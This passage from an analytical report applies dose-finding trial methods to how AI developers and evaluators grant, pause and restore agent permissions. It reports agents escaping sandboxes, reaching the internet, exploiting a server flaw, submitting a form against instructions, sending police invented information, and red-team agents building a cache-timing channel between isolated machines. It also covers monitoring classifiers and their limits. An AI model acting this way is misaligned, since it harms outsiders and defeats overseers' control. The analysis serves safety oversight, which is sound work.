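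Better barriers reduce the share of harmful attempts that succeed, even if the model behaves as before. In AISI's July test, agents acted against outsiders in 8.2% of runs. If new barriers stopped 99% of such attempts, the rate of harmful acts would fall to about 0.08%. Yet 1,000 runs at that rate would still produce 0.8 harmful acts on average, so a restart needs a limit on the number of runs as well as better barriers.

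#### Anthropic

Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed it by 31 August. The broadcaster CNA reports that the company had built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

This in effect defines a harm event and sets a stopping rule for each run. It detects attempts rather than damage, so evaluators get earlier warning. They should still count each blocked attempt as a harm event. If they counted only completed escapes, a good classifier would make a dangerous model appear safe, and the owners might then give the model access to a system without the classifier.

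A rule for ending one task also doesn't cover the others. In a shared deployment, an agent might leave a password for other agents before the classifier stops it. A trial needs a second threshold, such as two flagged runs in a cohort, that pauses every run until someone has looked for a common cause.

In October, Anthropic moved back down the permission ladder by restricting internet access in its internal AI evaluations. Its wider review had found that models misused live websites in work unrelated to cybersecurity. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's scientific tool, found a flaw in one of its scripts and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In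 another run, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information.

Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, but it still restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It will keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a similar design, in which milder side effects slow dose increases before anyone suffers a serious one.

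The company has not said how reliable its new detection tools need to be. They blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases. If it tried 59 new and varied escape attempts and the tools blocked them all, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of attempts like those. It could then restore access to a short list of approved sites before opening the rest of the internet.

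#### The AI Security Institute

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and promised three changes before restarting them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had, as promised, tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Most evaluations could then resume. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI calls a first phase.

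Two of these conditions are fairly easy to check, since a team can tell whether a real-time monitor is working during a run. The third is harder to check, because a team can reassess a test and still leave in the features that provoked the harm. AISI had identified a very difficult task as one contributing factor. Under a dose-finding approach, the team would repeat the redesigned task in a simulated network and require a lower rate of attempted harm than the original version produced. AISI has already built simulations that could be used for this.

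AISI has also released optstop, open-source software that determines how many evaluation runs to make by continuing where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A version for access decisions could keep access at one level until the plausible range for the harm rate was entirely above or below the target. It would need to correct for repeated looks at the data, since an evaluator who checks after every run has many chances to stop on a chance result.

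#### OpenAI

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's most capable models reached the internet. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* attributes this to a misconfigured DNS server, a type of server that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. The models now use a stored copy of the web.

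Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its barriers, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes). The agents escaped from virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. According to Engadget, they also found a way to send messages between isolated machines by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

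The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI concluded its agents had found no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or routes that the monitors would notice. Routes that the monitors would notice are safe only if someone acts on the alert in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do during the July incident.

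A red team that stops finding flaws may have found them all or may have run out of ideas. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and OpenAI could do something similar. Suppose two red teams each find 20 flaws, and ten of those flaws are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests 40 in total, of which the teams have found 30 and missed ten. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and the estimate will be too low.

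The restriction applies to models still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that these models may not have finished their safety training, whereas customers use finished models. The same connection can therefore be acceptable for one version of a model but not for another. The post appeared on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders could not comment on its account of the safeguards before the restart.

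OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like. Business Standard describes the condition more loosely, saying training will stay offline until the company feels it has adequate safeguards. An outsider could not use either version to judge whether OpenAI later reconnected too early.

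#### Guidance from US agencies

The voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October cover restarts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an organisation should start or resume work only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Before restarting agents, staff should check that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted network destinations and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also suggest placing decoys, called canaries, in the environment to reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

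These are useful checks, and a trial's owners could repeat them before every increase in access. However, "satisfied with the risk" leaves the decision to leaders without limiting how much risk they may accept. They could follow the guidance whether they would accept a harm rate of 1% or 20%.

### Permission ladders for agents in use

#### A falling correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a promotion rule based on how often people have to correct an agent. It comes from the same two authors as the approval gate described earlier, but it measures something different. The agent has a separate level for each skill:

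| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe only | Works as usual |
| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every output |
| L1 | Prepare outputs for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Act independently | Steps in for exceptions |

The first move, from observing to drafting, needs only a person's permission after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs into windows of $N$ and calculates the share in each window that needed correction, $\rho(W)$. Promotion requires

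$$\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3}) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}.$$

To be promoted, an agent must have a correction rate that is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit. Its quality score must also pass if the organisation has a validated one, and a person must authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate exceeds another limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar.

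This is much closer to a dose-finding rule than anything in the releases or restarts. But Weber and Taneja leave $N$ and both correction limits as symbols, so an organisation has to choose the numbers.

The requirement for improvement also has an odd effect. An agent that never needs correction can't improve on zero, so it can never meet the first condition. To see how much this matters, suppose each window has 20 outputs, the limit is 5%, and the agent's true correction rate stays constant. The table compares the chance of meeting both conditions at one check with the chance that BOIN, the interval design described earlier, would raise access after its first 20 runs at a 5% target:

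| True rate | Weber and Taneja's conditions | BOIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 82% |
| 5% | 33% | 36% |
| 10% | 27% | 12% |
| 20% | 7% | 1% |

An agent that needs correction 10% of the time is more likely to qualify than one that needs it 1% of the time. The worse agent has more bad windows to improve on, so random variation in its results can look like learning. The quality score and the person who signs off could prevent some of these mistakes. A simpler fix would be to drop the improvement condition for agents already well below the limit.

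The number of corrections doesn't measure harm. A reviewer might fix the tone of ten emails, while an eleventh sends a customer's file to the wrong address. An organisation that based access on the number of corrections would need to count serious errors separately, with a stricter limit.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The results can also be used to adjust the measured rate. If a reviewer corrects 3% of outputs but catches only 60% of planted errors, the true error rate is probably nearer 5%.

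Planted errors can't solve the problem at the top level, where people no longer review most outputs. Corrections become rarer there even if the agent makes just as many mistakes, so the automatic demotion rule might never trigger. The system then depends on its checks for unfamiliar inputs and declining quality. Fully reviewing a random sample of outputs would keep the correction rate meaningful.

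Weber and Taneja's experiment used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing the answers and another scoring them. When the topics changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a change of method restored it. This suggests that software can detect and repair a modest decline in quality. No agent gained or lost permissions, so the experiment doesn't test the promotion rule.

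#### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases an agent's permissions on the evidence supporting them rather than on its recent score. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to current conditions. The agent gets only the authority that this evidence justifies under the organisation's policy, up to a ceiling that a person has set.

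Shajari's main example is a trading agent that evaluators approved under certain assumptions about market volatility. Those assumptions fail during a severe disruption, so the old tests no longer support the agent's permissions. The system might then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require approval for each one or limit the agent to making recommendations, even if the agent has made no mistake. The system can restore wider authority later if new evidence supports it.

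A dose-finding trial normally changes the level only in response to outcomes. Shajari's approach can change it before any harm occurs, which suits AI agents because a new model or prompt can suddenly make all earlier counts irrelevant. But the approach doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. A trial could, for instance by showing that a particular model with particular tools and a particular prompt has a harm rate below 5% at level 3. That result would no longer apply if any of those conditions changed.

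Levels of authority in this system also can't all be ranked in a single order. Suppose one agent can make large trades with approval and another can make small trades without it. Each is more restricted in one respect, so neither has strictly less authority. Partial-order designs address the same problem for drug combinations.

Lowering an agent's permissions may not stop actions that it has already started. In another of Shajari's examples, the system approves an order and queues it, then reduces the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. The approval records the version number of the agent's authority, which is 41. By the time the order leaves the queue, the version is 42, so the system rejects the order and requires a new approval. An access trial needs a similar check at the point where an action takes effect. Otherwise, an agent that has gone from level 5 back to level 3 could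 still have jobs in progress that use its old credentials.

Shajari tested the mechanism on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can restore authority and reject outdated actions as designed, but they do not show that it reduces harm in a real market.

### Numerical rules and judgement

The table sets these cases against the five parts of a dose-finding protocol. A dash stands for "none found".

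| Case | Levels | Harm event | Target rate | Sample size | Going back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected testers only | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak, select customers, subscribers | – | – | – | General pledge to slow development |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Subscribers and developers at launch | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's restart | – | Probing, escape or unexpected internet access | – | – | End the task |
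| AISI's restart | Most evaluations, then the rest | Unsanctioned action | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's restart | Offline, then broader access | – | – | – | – |
| Weber and Taneja | Four per skill | Output that needs correction | Symbol only | Symbol only | Automatic |
| Shajari | Several separate limits | Set by policy | Set by policy | – | When evidence no longer applies |

Two serious reasons to prefer judgement to a numerical rule are that the worst harms are too rare to count in a trial and that victims may not report them. SC Media notes that two of the organisations Anthropic's models had reached didn't know about the activity until Anthropic told them. A harm rate based on complaints would have missed both cases.

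Developers also replace their models quickly, so they may never have enough comparable runs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that evaluators can statistically predict results on new tasks drawn from the same set they tested, but warns that results may not carry over to other contexts. Even a precise estimate of one model's harm rate in one test environment may therefore be a poor guide to the next decision, and a formal rule can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

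AISI showed good judgement in July. When its staff discovered that one run had submitted malicious code to a real project, AISI stopped all related evaluations. One known case in 122 runs is a rate of 0.8%, so a team that mechanically applied a 5% target would have continued, even though nine more runs had also acted against outsiders.

But OpenAI's staff also used judgement when they let their test continue after the warning of 27 June. A written rule to stop at the first unauthorised channel would have ended the test sooner. It would have stopped AISI's runs too, so the two cases are stronger evidence for a strict stopping rule for breaches than for judgement in general.

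An unstated threshold is also impossible to check. If OpenAI reconnects its training to the internet next year, it can say its safeguards now justify the decision, and nobody outside the company will be able to show otherwise. The company could even lower its standard without noticing, especially if a competitor is ahead. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires evaluators to make their assumptions explicit. The threshold is one of the most important to state, because a published figure such as 5% gives people something more specific to dispute than the word "adequate".

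A published number still depends on judgement, since somebody has to choose the tasks, define harm and decide which runs are comparable. Astra's figures of 0% and 29.2% show how much those choices matter. Doctors running dose-finding trials use judgement alongside a calculated number, as when the investigators in the leukaemia trial chose a lower dose than the calculated one.

Access teams could formalise that caution by letting staff use their judgement to hold or lower access at any time, but never to raise it beyond what the numerical rule allows. The rule would then limit the effect of commercial pressure, while experienced staff could still respond to unforeseen dangers. For harms too rare to measure, the written condition for raising access would apply to the barriers instead. It could specify, for example, how many new escape attempts they must block before the next increase.

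The owners would also need to record each override and the reason for it. SC Media's commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a receipt showing which version ran, which configuration applied and who approved it. If the receipt also included the threshold and the harm count, an outside auditor could reconstruct why access rose and whether the owners had followed their rule.
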